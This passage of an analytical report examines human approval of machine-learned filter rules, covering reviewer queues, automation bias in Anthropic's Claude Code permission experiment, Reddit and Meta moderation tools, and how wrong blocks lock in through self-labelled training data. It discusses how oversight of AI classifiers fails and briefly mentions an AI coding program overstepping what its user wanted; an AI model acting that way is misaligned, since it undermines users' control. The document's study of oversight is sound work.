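If the hourly number of attacks doubles every four hours, an eight-hour delay lets through about 870 attacks, compared with 400 at a constant rate. If it doubles every hour, the delay lets through about 18,400. If the scammers give up after three hours, a delay of any length lets through at most 150, and a rule approved after eight hours is useless. A rule is also useless if the scammers have reworded the message so that it no longer matches, which is a particular weakness of text patterns.

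The chance of a bad rule is the hardest figure to estimate. An operator can estimate it from the share of earlier rules that its reviewers rightly rejected, but a new filter has no such history. If the chance is 1% instead of 5%, skipping approval costs only 144 even when a bad rule is discovered after 72 hours, and automatic deployment is the better choice. Better automatic tests lower the chance by removing faults before the reviewer sees them. Careless review also lowers it, because the formula includes only the faults that a reviewer would have caught.

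Besides having a person review the rule before release or not at all, an operator can release it immediately and have a person review it within the same eight hours. No attacks get through while the rule awaits review, and the expected number of wrongful blocks is 0.05 × 200 × 8 = 80, which is well below the expected harm from either other choice. The length of the delay no longer affects which order is better, because a bad rule causes wrongful blocks for exactly as long as the attacks would otherwise have continued. The rule stops 50 attacks an hour and causes an average of 10 wrongful blocks an hour, so review before release is better only if a wrongful block is more than five times as harmful as an attack.

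That could be true of a rule that closes sellers' accounts or silences people in the last hours before an election, and the operator should wait for approval before deploying such a rule. If a rule only holds messages for later delivery, it is usually better to review it while it runs. The figure of 80 depends on the review happening on time and on the reviewer examining a live rule as carefully as one awaiting approval.

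## How much review people can do, and how well they do it

Reviewing a rule while it runs, or soon after software writes it, only works if a reviewer is free. Reviewers can't keep up if too many rules arrive, and their review is worth waiting for only if they catch enough faults.

### How a queue forms

Suppose that the marketplace's review team can handle two rules an hour on average, and that new rules arrive at random times. In the simplest model of a queue, in which review times also vary at random, the mean time from a rule's arrival to the end of its review is

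mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity and arrivals are both in rules per hour.

| Rules arriving per hour | Share of time the team is busy | Mean time to finish a review | Mean number of rules waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 hour | 1 |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5 hours | 9 |
| 1.95 | 97.5% | 20 hours | 39 |

When 1.95 rules arrive an hour instead of 1.8, the workload rises by only 8%, but the delay quadruples. A team can't save its idle time for later, so if nothing arrives for an hour and then five rules arrive together, four of them have to wait. A team that is busy 97.5% of the time has few quiet periods in which to catch up. If three rules arrive every hour, the backlog grows by eight rules in an eight-hour shift.

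For the parcel scam, the longest review delay worth accepting was 4.8 hours if the operator would discover a bad rule within 24 hours, and 14.4 hours if discovery took 72. If a team receives 1.8 rules an hour, its delay exceeds the shorter limit, and at 1.95 it exceeds both. The formula counts only hours on duty, so the actual delay is longer for a team that doesn't work overnight.

When people write the rules, reviewers receive them only as fast as the writers can produce them. Sangfor's staff used to take 40 to 90 hours per threat, so a reviewer who needed an hour for each would rarely have had two waiting. When software drafts and tests a text pattern in minutes, approval becomes the slowest step, and faster software only lengthens the queue. Software may also write many rules against one kind of attack, as HARD did when it accumulated 97 command patterns, so merging overlapping rules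 before review would save time.

Some systems produce so few rules that reviewers could keep up. Sangfor retrains its filter only about once a week, so one person could spend a whole day on each version. Workload is therefore a good argument against having people approve every rule when a system writes many narrow ones, but not when it occasionally retrains a single model.

A team can shorten its backlog by reading faster. If 1.95 rules arrive an hour, cutting the average review from 30 minutes to 20 raises capacity to three rules an hour and reduces the mean time from arrival to decision from 20 hours to 57 minutes. The team's figures show this improvement the same day, but not any additional faults that the reviewers miss.

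### How well people check a machine's proposals

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. People may fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a rule approver overlooks a fault that the tests didn't flag. They may also follow the machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong, as when an approver accepts a high-scoring rule even after seeing harmless messages in its log.

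*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or proposed laws. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some relied on officials' freedom to override it, and some required "meaningful" oversight, in which officials understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. Green concluded that most research contradicts the assumption behind all three approaches, that people can reliably oversee algorithms.

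In one of the studies he cites, police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. When American judges departed from the advice of software that assesses defendants' risk, they often did so to detain people it had recommended for release. Automation bias also persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to check the machine. But in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who used a tool to screen reports of child neglect overrode many of its errors.

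Most of this research concerns judgements about one person at a time, often predictions that nobody can check on the spot. Someone approving a rule can run it on last month's messages first, so approvers may do better than the judges and police officers did. Green's proposed remedy applies more directly to filters. He argues that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show evidence that its form of human oversight works and obtain public approval. For a filter's operator, the equivalent evidence would be the share of faulty rules its approvers catch.

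More recent figures come from Claude Code, an Anthropic program that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask users to approve most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. To find out whether people noticed the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

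The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. For learned rules, it matters more how often the testers caught what the classifier missed, because an approver normally sees only what has already passed the software's tests. Of the 116 commands that the classifier would have allowed, the testers refused six, or about 5%. Using both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The earlier example of 100 bad rules assumed that an approver would reject half of those that passed the tests, but at the testers' rate the approver would reject about one in twenty.

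The experiment is limited as evidence about rule approval for several reasons. Anthropic sells the product and used the results to justify changing its default setting. The testers' own projects weren't at risk, and they were approving commands while doing other work, whereas approving rules might be somebody's main job. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers wrongly refused. The classifier also did worse in an earlier test, where it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the program had overstepped what its user wanted. Anthropic acknowledged then that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who was carefully approving every action by hand.

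Testers also got worse at detecting dangerous commands as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of them early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Tiredness could explain this, or a growing expectation that the next command would be harmless too. Expectation may play a similar role in image searches, where Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people miss a target more often when targets are rare. It's also possible that the testers who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest.

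If rarity is part of the cause, better automatic tests make the approver's job harder, because fewer of the rules that reach the approver are faulty. Operators could partly offset this by planting rules with known faults in the queue, which they might do anyway to test their approvers. If one rule in 100 is faulty, adding nine planted rules to every 100 raises the share to about one in 11 and gives approvers 9% more rules to review.

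People who receive too many requests may also stop reviewing altogether. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a permission request. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission requests. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the program proposed. A learned rule resembles a plan more than a single command, since it determines many later actions and usually comes up for review less often than a command does. That is some reason to expect people to review rules more closely than commands, although users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

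### What a reviewer needs to see

Reviewers can judge a rule much better when they see its effects than when they see only the rule. Software could also give them a written argument for each rule, but this may do harm. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust an algorithm's recommendations even when the recommendations were wrong. An operator could therefore have reviewers look at the messages a rule would block, and record a decision, before they read the software's argument for it. Anthropic's engineers took a similar precaution with auto mode. Its classifier sees the user's messages and the program's commands, but not the program's account of what it is doing, because that account might lead the classifier to allow something dangerous.

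Volunteer moderators on Reddit, the discussion site, have long had to judge rules without seeing their effects. Many write keyword rules for the AutoModerator program, which removed about 103.6 million posts and comments in 2021. *ModSandbox* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with five of these moderators. They had no way to estimate what a rule would do before switching it on, and they struggled to find wrongful removals afterwards. They also found it hard to tell which part of a faulty rule had caused the problem and to decide how to change the rule. Two tested rules by posting from spare accounts, but this only showed how a rule treated the few posts they thought of.

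ModSandbox runs a draft rule on a community's past posts without affecting them. The moderator supplies a few examples of posts the rule should catch, and the software measures how closely every other post resembles them. Posts that the rule catches may be false positives if they look unlike the examples, and posts that it misses may be false negatives if they look similar. The software lists the most likely mistakes first and marks which words triggered which part of the rule.

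Song and colleagues tested ModSandbox with 20 moderators, who wrote rules for two invented tasks on a forum about computing careers. One task was to find posts by people without a computing degree who asked about getting a computing job, and the other was to find posts related to Covid-19. All 20 first used a basic tool that resembled Reddit's own. Ten then revised their rules with ModSandbox, while the other ten revised theirs with the basic tool.

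The table shows how much the moderators in each group agreed on which posts to catch. The measure, Fleiss' kappa, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Task | Tool for the second attempt | Agreement after the first attempt | Agreement after the second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs without a degree | Basic tool | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| Jobs without a degree | ModSandbox | 0.037 | 0.156 |
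| Covid-19 | Basic tool | 0.773 | 0.676 |
| Covid-19 | ModSandbox | 0.614 | 0.732 |

Agreement rose in both tasks with ModSandbox and fell in both without it, but it was still very low for the jobs task. Ten moderators can also agree on a bad rule, and Song and colleagues did not measure the rules' accuracy because the two people they hired to label the posts often disagreed about what belonged in each category. ModSandbox's ranking was less useful for Covid-19, where it did little better than Reddit's usual ways of sorting posts.

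Six of the ten moderators who kept the basic tool left their rules unchanged in both tasks. They said they were already satisfied and that the second attempt felt repetitive. Asking an approver to review a rule again may therefore achieve little unless the approver also gets new evidence.

Reddit began offering something similar in August 2026. According to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026), a tool called Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a community's rule. Moderators still write the rules. They can test a rule on older posts before switching it on, and read logs that show why the software acted. They also choose whether a suspected violation is queued for a person to check, filtered, or removed automatically. Social Media Today quotes Reddit as saying that moderators can choose which rules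 the software enforces automatically.

Testing on old posts matters more for rules applied by a language model than for keyword rules, because nobody can tell from the words "no low-effort posts" how the model will apply them. A moderator can start cautiously by having a new rule send posts to the queue for a week, then switch to automatic removal if the log contains few mistakes. But a queue only helps if someone has time to read it, and testing on old posts can't show how a rule will treat posts about future events.

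More than 700 communities had tried Rules Hub by August. Reddit made it available to newly created communities and planned a wider release later in the year, but said it wasn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Rules Hub and two related tools will eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work, while some of AutoModerator's other features will remain.

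A person reviewing a retrained filter has no rule to read, so in practice they approve test results. An overall score is a poor basis for that decision, and the reviewer would probably learn more from the messages on which the old and new filters disagree. Suppose both filters judge the same million messages, and the new one blocks 1,700 that the old one passed and passes 300 that the old one blocked. The reviewer can read 100 from each group to estimate how many of the changes are mistakes, and can ignore the 998,000 messages on which the filters agree. This method can't reveal harmful messages that both filters pass or harmless ones that both block.

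### The dispute over Meta's moderators

Meta has been replacing some of its human reviewers with software. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied human moderators. In 2025, language models had already taken over about half of the requests for human moderation, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which cites the Financial Times. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026.

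Meta says that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and catch 10% more real violations. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026), however, several employees told The Guardian in November that the systems misunderstand context, especially in languages other than English, and often delete posts that should stay up. Some moderation teams had shrunk to a half or a third of their former size, and one employee called them "skeleton teams". Users whose posts or accounts were removed also found it much harder to reach anyone who could reverse the decision.

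Both accounts could be true. Suppose that people wrongly decide 5% of cases and that software's error rate is 13% lower, at 4.35%. If people handled 1,000 cases a day and the software handles 2,000, daily mistakes rise from 50 to 87. The software could also do better on average but poorly in particular languages. Meta's figures come from its own tests. Infobae found no independent check of them, and no description of how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included.

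Outside evidence is also inconclusive. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. These are only the cases it could document, and the increase may partly reflect more reporting. The count doesn't show whether each decision was wrong or whether AI made it.

The dispute is about single decisions, such as whether to remove one post. Meta has not proposed letting software approve its own rules. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says people will still write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. Before a system makes real decisions, Meta compares the system's judgements with those of its most experienced reviewers. Meta promises to use AI ahead of existing methods only where the AI has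 consistently outperformed them in all of Meta's tests.

We therefore can't infer from Meta's 13% whether a person would notice that a new policy is too broad, or that a retrained model has got worse in Tamil. A moderator who makes more mistakes than software on individual posts might still be good at spotting a bad rule, given an hour and a list of the posts it would remove. The employees' account is slightly more relevant, because if Meta loses people who know a language well, it will have fewer people to question a model's test results in that language. One insider also complained that such a fast rollout had too little oversight. But these are the impressions of a few anonymous employees, and they don't show how often anyone at Meta approved a faulty model or policy.

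### Dividing limited reviewer time

When an operator has more rules than its staff can examine properly, the staff can review every rule briefly, a random sample thoroughly, or only the riskiest rules. The comparison below assumes that software produces 100 rules a week that pass its tests, five of them faulty, and that reviewers have ten hours in total. A brief review takes six minutes and catches 14% of faults, roughly the testers' rate in Anthropic's experiment. A thorough review takes 30 minutes, includes running the rule on past messages, and catches 80% of faults, which is a guess. The last row assumes that three of the five faulty rules are among the 20 that the operator ranks as riskiest.

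| How reviewers spend ten hours | Rules reviewed | Faulty rules among them | Faulty rules caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rule briefly | 100 | 5 | 0.7 |
| A random sample thoroughly | 20 | 1 | 0.8 |
| The riskiest rules thoroughly | 20 | 3 | 2.4 |

Reviewing every rule briefly catches about as many faults as reviewing a random fifth of them thoroughly, and it catches more if brief reviews find over 16% of faults. It is the only one of the three options that meets a requirement for human approval of every rule, because the other two release 80 rules a week that nobody has seen. Reviewing all 100 thoroughly would take 50 hours. If an operator requires approval of every rule but provides only ten hours a week for review, reviewers must either keep their reviews brief or let a backlog build up.

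Reviewing the riskiest rules catches the most faults, and probably the most harmful ones, but this advantage depends on how well the operator ranks them. If the ranking is no better than chance, reviewers catch 0.8 faulty rules a week, the same as with the random sample. The operator might not find out, because nobody examines the rules at the bottom of the list.

A random sample provides that information. After ten weeks, reviewers would have examined 200 randomly chosen rules and found about eight faulty ones. Because thorough reviews miss 20% of faults, the operator could estimate that about 5% of all its rules were faulty. It could then use that estimate to decide whether it needs more reviewers or better tests.

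Most operators would probably do best to combine the two. Each week, reviewers could examine the 16 riskiest rules and four chosen at random from the other 84. If the faults are spread evenly among the 20 riskiest rules, this catches about 2.0 faulty rules a week instead of 2.4. But the operator also checks 40 lower-ranked rules every ten weeks, and if several turn out to be faulty, it knows that its ranking needs improving.

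Some rules need more than one reviewer, because careful people disagree about what to block. *Venire* (2024) cites audits in which online moderators disagreed about up to 16% and 23% of decisions. Sending every case to a panel would be far too much work for volunteer teams, so Venire uses machine learning to send only the cases that moderators are likely to disagree about. An operator could treat learned rules the same way, asking for a second opinion on a rule about a disputed border but not on one about parcel fees.

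Rejecting mistaken triggers before the software writes rules from them can also save reviewers time. If a team can review two rules an hour and receives 1.95, the mean time to finish a review is 20 hours. If other staff reject one trigger in ten, the team receives about 1.76 rules an hour, and the mean time falls to about four hours.

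## How a wrong rule can stay in force unnoticed

Reviewers will miss some faulty rules, however an operator divides their time. The harm from those rules depends on how soon someone discovers the fault. Earlier examples assumed this would take 24 or 72 hours, but real errors have lasted for months. Wrong blocks attract little attention, and a filter that learns from its own blocks can count them as evidence that it was right.

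### Why few people notice a wrong block

A buyer who pays a fake release fee usually finds out and complains to the marketplace or the bank. When the filter blocks an honest seller's message, the buyer doesn't know the message existed, and the seller may assume the buyer has lost interest. Even a seller who learns of the block may reword the message instead of reporting it. The operator hears about the mistake only if the seller knows about it, finds the appeal form and thinks an appeal is worth the trouble.

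Operators can mistake users' silence for accuracy. *The War Against Spam* (2007), Google's account of fighting email abuse, says that users rarely feel the need to check their spam folders, and treats this as proof that the filter is precise. The filter may well have been precise, but people who never open the folder can't find the mistakes in it. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) treats the same habit as a problem, because users who never check mail marked as spam correct the filter only when it delivers spam, so every correction pushes it towards blocking more. The paper warns that such feedback can severely impair simple learning methods that adjust after each mistake.

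Payment companies face the same imbalance. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes a system tested on payments at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Companies discover missed fraud when customers dispute a payment or staff investigate it. A blocked payment never goes through, so nobody finds out whether it was honest.

### The selective labels problem

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone learns the true outcome of a case. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether that defendant would have returned for trial. Judges release defendants who seem likely to return, so a program that predicts well for released defendants may do badly for those kept in jail.

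The paper's partial solution relies on differences between judges. Lenient judges release more people, so more outcomes are known for their cases, and researchers can use those cases to estimate how a program would perform if it released fewer people. A single filter that applies the same standard to every message has no such variation. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) makes the more general point that the data for evaluating a new system come from the system it is meant to improve.

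Retraining can make the problem worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that one round of training on accepted cases alone can leave a model as far from the right one as its settings allow. Their proof uses a simple artificial example, which also works for the marketplace. Suppose that every message is harmless and that nine in ten contain a link. The filter has a single weight, θ, which can be anything from 0 to a maximum B. A message scores −θ if it contains a link and +θ if it doesn't, and it passes if its score is at least 0. The filter estimates the chance that a message is harmless as

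1 / (1 + e^(−score))

If training used the true labels of all messages, it would set θ to 0, and the filter would let everything through. But if θ starts slightly above 0, the filter blocks every message with a link and gets labels only for the others. Those are all harmless, and the filter makes no mistakes on them, but a higher θ makes it more confident about them, so training raises θ to B. If B is 5, the filter then gives a message with a link a 0.7% chance of being harmless, when the true figure is 100%.

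The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often. A more flexible filter might learn from the same data that nearly all messages are harmless and start to pass links again. Content filters also have an advantage over courts, because a person can read a blocked message and often see at once that it is harmless, whereas nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. An operator that stores its blocked messages can therefore recover many of the missing labels by paying someone to read them.

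### How wrong blocks become training examples

The problem is more serious when the operator stores blocked messages in the training data as harmful instead of leaving them out. The filter's mistakes then support the rule that caused them. This is lock-in, and it takes four steps. The example starts with a rule about as bad as the parcel rule was before the software added an exception for couriers.

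1. Blocking. Each day the rule blocks 900 scams and 10,000 harmless messages.
2. Storage. The marketplace records all 10,900 as harmful. Of the 10,000 honest senders, 2% appeal, and half of those 200 appeals succeed. Staff relabel 100 messages as harmless, and the other 9,900 keep the wrong label.
3. Training. The next version of the filter learns from 10,800 supposedly harmful messages, of which only 900 are scams. It may also start to block similar messages that the original rule didn't match.
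4. Testing. The software draws its test set from the same store, so the test contains the same mistakes.

The last step makes the error hard to correct. Suppose the test set has 1,000 messages from the harmful store and 1,000 harmless ones that the filter delivered. About 83 of the messages from the harmful store are scams, and the other 917 are mislabeled ordinary messages. The table compares the existing rule with a corrected one that blocks all the scams and nothing else.

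| | According to the stored labels | According to the true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the day's blocks that were right | 99.1% | 8.3% |
| F1 of the existing rule | 100% | 15.3% |
| F1 of the corrected rule | 15.3% | 100% |

Scored against the stored labels, the correction lowers F1, so software that accepts a change only if F1 doesn't fall, as Lattice does, would reject it. Lattice also generates its own test cases, but these would not help if the same faulty rule or model labelled them.

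Rolling back the rule or letting it expire does not remove the labels it produced. If the marketplace withdrew the rule after 30 days, the store would still contain 297,000 harmless messages marked as harmful. A classifier trained on them could keep blocking the same sellers, and nobody would find a written rule to explain why.

People's reactions can also hide the original mistake. Once sellers learn that messages about parcels and fees disappear, they choose other words. Scammers may then account for most of the remaining messages about parcel fees, which would raise the rule's precision even though honest sellers have lost a normal way of describing delivery. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (2026) explores a related effect in a simulated social network where an error-prone classifier guides enforcement and users adjust what they post in response. The share of productive content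 fell to about 32%, while dangerous content rose from 20% to about 22% because some users moved into it faster than enforcement removed it. The effect was mild, and real users may behave differently, but an operator can't assume that traffic after a rule takes effect resembles the traffic before.

### What recent experiments have measured

Direct measurements of lock-in are hard to find for working content filters. The closest evidence comes from fraud and malware detection, where researchers have seen both severe overblocking and successful learning from a system's own labels.

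Tan and colleagues replayed nine weeks of real payments, 16,140 in all, of which 5.04% were fraudulent. In one system they compared, a language model wrote itself free-text lessons every week from past outcomes, and the lessons were not tested. The table shows the share of payments that each of three models blocked with no learning, with these untested lessons, and with SR-Fraud, the researchers' own system.

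| Model | No learning | Unchecked lessons | SR-Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 41.4% | 6.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 5.1% | 32.2% | 4.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6.0% | 14.8% | 6.1% |

With unchecked lessons, GPT-5.4 blocked about 6,690 payments when only 813 were fraudulent, so at least 5,870 of the blocks were wrong. The lessons helped all three models catch more fraud, so an operator that counted only missed fraud would have seen an improvement. But Tan and colleagues adapted the rival method themselves, and the sample contained a larger share of fraud than normal traffic does. The experiment also doesn't isolate lock-in, since overbroad lessons could cause this overblocking without any feedback from earlier blocks.

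SR-Fraud lets a language model propose rules but admits only those that pass statistical tests on past payments. It decides whether it can safely release some of the payments it blocks by looking at slightly less suspicious payments that went through. This is a sensible substitute for the blocked payments' missing outcomes, but it is still a guess. The system re-examines its blocking rules every week and drops a rule only if recent evidence puts the rule's precision clearly below the required level and the rule also fails its original test. This prevents one unlucky week from removing a good rule, but it also makes a bad rule harder to remove, because each rule blocks the payments that could have provided evidence against it.

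*Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents in a simulated company, includes a case where the labels come partly from the system under review. One task asks the agent to examine 308 couriers whom an automated risk engine had warned but never deactivated, and to deactivate those who steal orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra trained several models on past cases, counting a courier as a thief if the engine had deactivated that courier or staff had confirmed a theft. On later data it scored 0.932, meaning it ranked a courier with the "thief" label above one without it about 93% of the time. This score measures how well Astra reproduced the labels, including the engine's own decisions. Other company data contained evidence that could separate thieves from unlucky couriers. Astra noted that its labels were only proxies, and the task's instructions had recommended them, so the example is better evidence of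 how easily people can build such a loop than of what the model would have chosen.

Malware researchers call the resulting damage self-poisoning. Some malware detectors retrain on their own confident predictions to save the cost of human labels. *ADAPT* (2025) explains that these predictions become less reliable when malware changes, and the wrong ones reinforce themselves. *JailbreaksOverTime*, by contrast, found that a jailbreak detector did as well when retrained weekly on its own labels as on true ones. Both findings can hold, because a filter may do little harm by learning from itself if its labels are nearly all right and it retrains before attacks have changed much. The parcel rule fails the first condition, since more than 90% of its initial labels are wrong.

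Human labels can keep a wrong rule from staying in force if they cover the right cases. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes an online shopping company's risk system that starts retraining when a seven-day average of its main performance score drops by 5%. The new training data include cases that experts have annotated and corrected. Over 90 days, performance recovered after updates and trended upward. But only a falling score triggers retraining, so a rule that wrongly blocked a kind of case the score didn't cover could stay in force while the system appeared to work well.

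### A cartoon in Meta's matching database

The best-documented case of a wrong entry staying in force began with a human decision. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta's software removed it 16 months later, in January 2022, because it matched an entry in one of Meta's Media Matching Service banks, which are databases of images that reviewers have judged to break a rule. The software converts each image into a string of data called a hash, which it can use to find copies among new uploads or existing posts.

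The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions and can overturn them, investigated the case. Its *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains that a reviewer had mistakenly put the cartoon in a bank for criminal organisations. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters this kind of bank. Either two people made the same mistake or the safeguard failed, and the Board doesn't say which. When the Colombian user appealed, Meta kept the post down but cited a different policy, on violence and incitement. Meta later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

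Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 of the appeals (98%). Meta restored the individual posts but left the image in the bank, so the software could go on removing other copies. The appeals set off an automatic alert to Meta's engineers around the time the Colombian user's post was removed. When the Board raised the case a month later, nobody had reviewed the image and taken it out of the bank.

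Meta calculated the total number of removals for the Board but barred the Board from publishing it, arguing that the figure didn't accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. Without the total, outsiders can't tell what share of users appealed. If 2% did, as in the parcel example, the 215 appeals would imply more than 10,000 removals, but the true share could be far higher or lower.

The Board recommended that Meta reassess any banked image that attracts many appeals with a high success rate, set and meet time limits for removing wrong entries after an alert, and publish the error rates of its banks for each content policy.

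Meta partly accepted the first recommendation. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2023) says that more of its teams would probably adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends a group of banked images after a small number of successful appeals if the success rate is high enough. In response to the second, Meta promised to work towards time limits for each bank, which it said would probably differ. For some established banks, staff already identified heavily appealed entries within 48 hours for possible review. Meta declined to publish error rates in the form that the Board requested, saying that figures for single banks could confuse people because other parts of the system might correct the errors later. In the cartoon's case, appeals corrected the decisions on 210 posts, but the cartoon stayed in the bank.

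### Discord's bans

Discord, a chat platform with more than 200 million monthly users, kept thousands of innocent people out of their accounts even though its staff reviewed flagged content. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. Discord's software compares uploads with known harmful material and flags similar images. A member of staff always reviews the flagged content because the matching can produce false positives. The software is supposed to pause the user's uploads during the review, but a bug made it ban the account instead. The same bug stopped the ban from ending automatically after staff had cleared the user.

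Discord says this affected about 8,200 accounts from May until early July 2026, and about 200 more over the weekend of 4 and 5 July. According to its chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, pictures of grids caused only the weekend's 200 bans and other harmless images caused the rest, although some headlines blamed grids for all of them. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) describes perceptual hashing, a common form of image matching. The software shrinks a black-and-white copy of an image, divides it into squares and records how bright each square is compared with its neighbours. This reduces a chessboard to little more than its pattern of light and dark, which might explain a false match, although Discord refers only to "similarity matching" in its statement.

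*Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports one user's claim that Discord permanently suspended their account for child sexual abuse material after they posted a Minecraft screenshot. Discord says it has reinstated everyone, but other users dispute this in a note beneath the company's post, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026).

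A ban is much harder to overlook than a missing message, yet the problem lasted about two months. According to Dellinger, the weekend's bans finally got Discord's attention. They weren't unusually numerous. Even if the bug began on 1 May, 8,200 bans by 3 July is an average of about 128 a day, which is more than the weekend's daily average. The weekend's bans may have drawn attention because the images looked alike, so users could compare their experiences and see a pattern. If the same 200 people had posted unrelated photographs, each ban might have seemed to be an isolated case.

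If Discord's account is right, its reviewers did their job, but their decisions had no effect. The lesson is only that human review can't protect anyone unless its result controls what the software does. An approval gate could have the same fault if, for example, a reviewer's rejection went into a log that the release program didn't read. The Discord case isn't evidence about how well people review learned rules, and nobody has shown that Discord's software learned a bad rule from its mistakes.

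### Approval can preserve a mistake too

In the cartoon case, people approved one wrong entry, and software then made many removals based on it. This partly supports the argument, sometimes made by critics of automatic deployment, that automation makes errors persist. But the kind of approval requirement these critics want was already in force when the entry was approved.

The appeals record gives a rough idea of how two people can both miss such an error. Five of the 215 appeals failed, so about 2.3% of the decisions on this cartoon were wrong. If two reviewers each had that chance of error and judged independently, both would be wrong about once in 1,850 images, and a company that checked a million such images would expect about 540 wrong entries. Reviewers are likely to make the same mistakes if they see the same misleading explanation or an image with its context missing, which would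 raise the number.

Approval can also give a mistake more influence over later decisions. The Oversight Board notes that Meta's banks can provide guidance to reviewers looking at banked content. A wrong entry could therefore sway the person who might have corrected it, though most reviewers of the cartoon evidently weren't swayed. Software can similarly treat agreement between people as proof. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in missing labels where experts decide consistently, but recommends this for training only when there is reason to believe that the consistency comes from expertise. Agreement between two reviewers on a cartoon in a language that neither knows well may not come from expertise.

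In the parcel example, an approver who looked only at the scores would probably reject the correction, because it scores 15.3% and the existing rule scores 100%. An approver who read the messages on which the two versions disagree would see the mistake, because all of them are ordinary messages from sellers. Approval helps against lock-in when the approver uses evidence that didn't come from the filter.

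### Finding a wrong rule and removing its effects

The most direct source of such evidence is a blind review of blocked messages. The operator mixes a random sample of blocked messages with messages that passed, and asks reviewers to label them all without knowing what the filter decided, so that they aren't tempted to agree with it. In a sample of 100 messages that the parcel rule blocked, about 92 would be harmless, so reviewers could discover the problem in an afternoon.

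The operator should sample each rule separately. If the marketplace blocks 50,000 messages a day and one narrow rule accounts for 20 of them, a random sample of 500 blocks would usually include none from that rule. Reviewing 20 blocks from every rule would almost certainly expose any rule that was wrong half the time. If only 10% of a rule's blocks were wrong, reviewers would still have a 12% chance of finding no mistake, so they would need larger samples, as the 3/n bound implies. For the cartoon, where every removal concerned the same image, one careful reviewer would probably have been enough. Sampling would not have helped Discord's users, because staff had already cleared them. Discord needed a count of cleared accounts that were still banned, which should always be close to zero.

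Audits also make retraining safer. Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that doesn't guess a label for each rejected case. It uses a range for the probability of a good outcome and trains against the worst case within that range. For one common type of simple model, they prove that after one round of training

distance from the model trained on all labels ≤ (R / γ) × average of (rejected × width of the range)

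"Rejected" is 1 for a rejected case and 0 for an accepted one, R is a limit on the size of the inputs, and γ measures how sharply the training loss curves. If a filter blocks 1% of messages and its operator knows nothing about the blocked messages, the range runs from 0 to 1 and the average is 0.01. If audits narrow the range to a width of 0.1, the average falls to 0.001 and the possible error shrinks in proportion. In the researchers' lending experiments, the method's results were close to those of retraining with every label.

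Some harm isn't visible in the message itself, for instance when an ordinary-looking link leads to a fake payment page. To learn about such cases, the operator can deliver a small random share of the messages it would otherwise block and check the results. If the marketplace let through 1% of the parcel rule's blocks, it would deliver about 100 harmless messages and nine scams a day. Each delivered message would count as 100 blocked ones in its estimates. The operator would have to ask buyers what happened, since they may not report a scam. A payment company could do the same with small payments and wait for disputes. Nobody should do it with child abuse images or instructions for weapons, because even one delivery may do serious harm.

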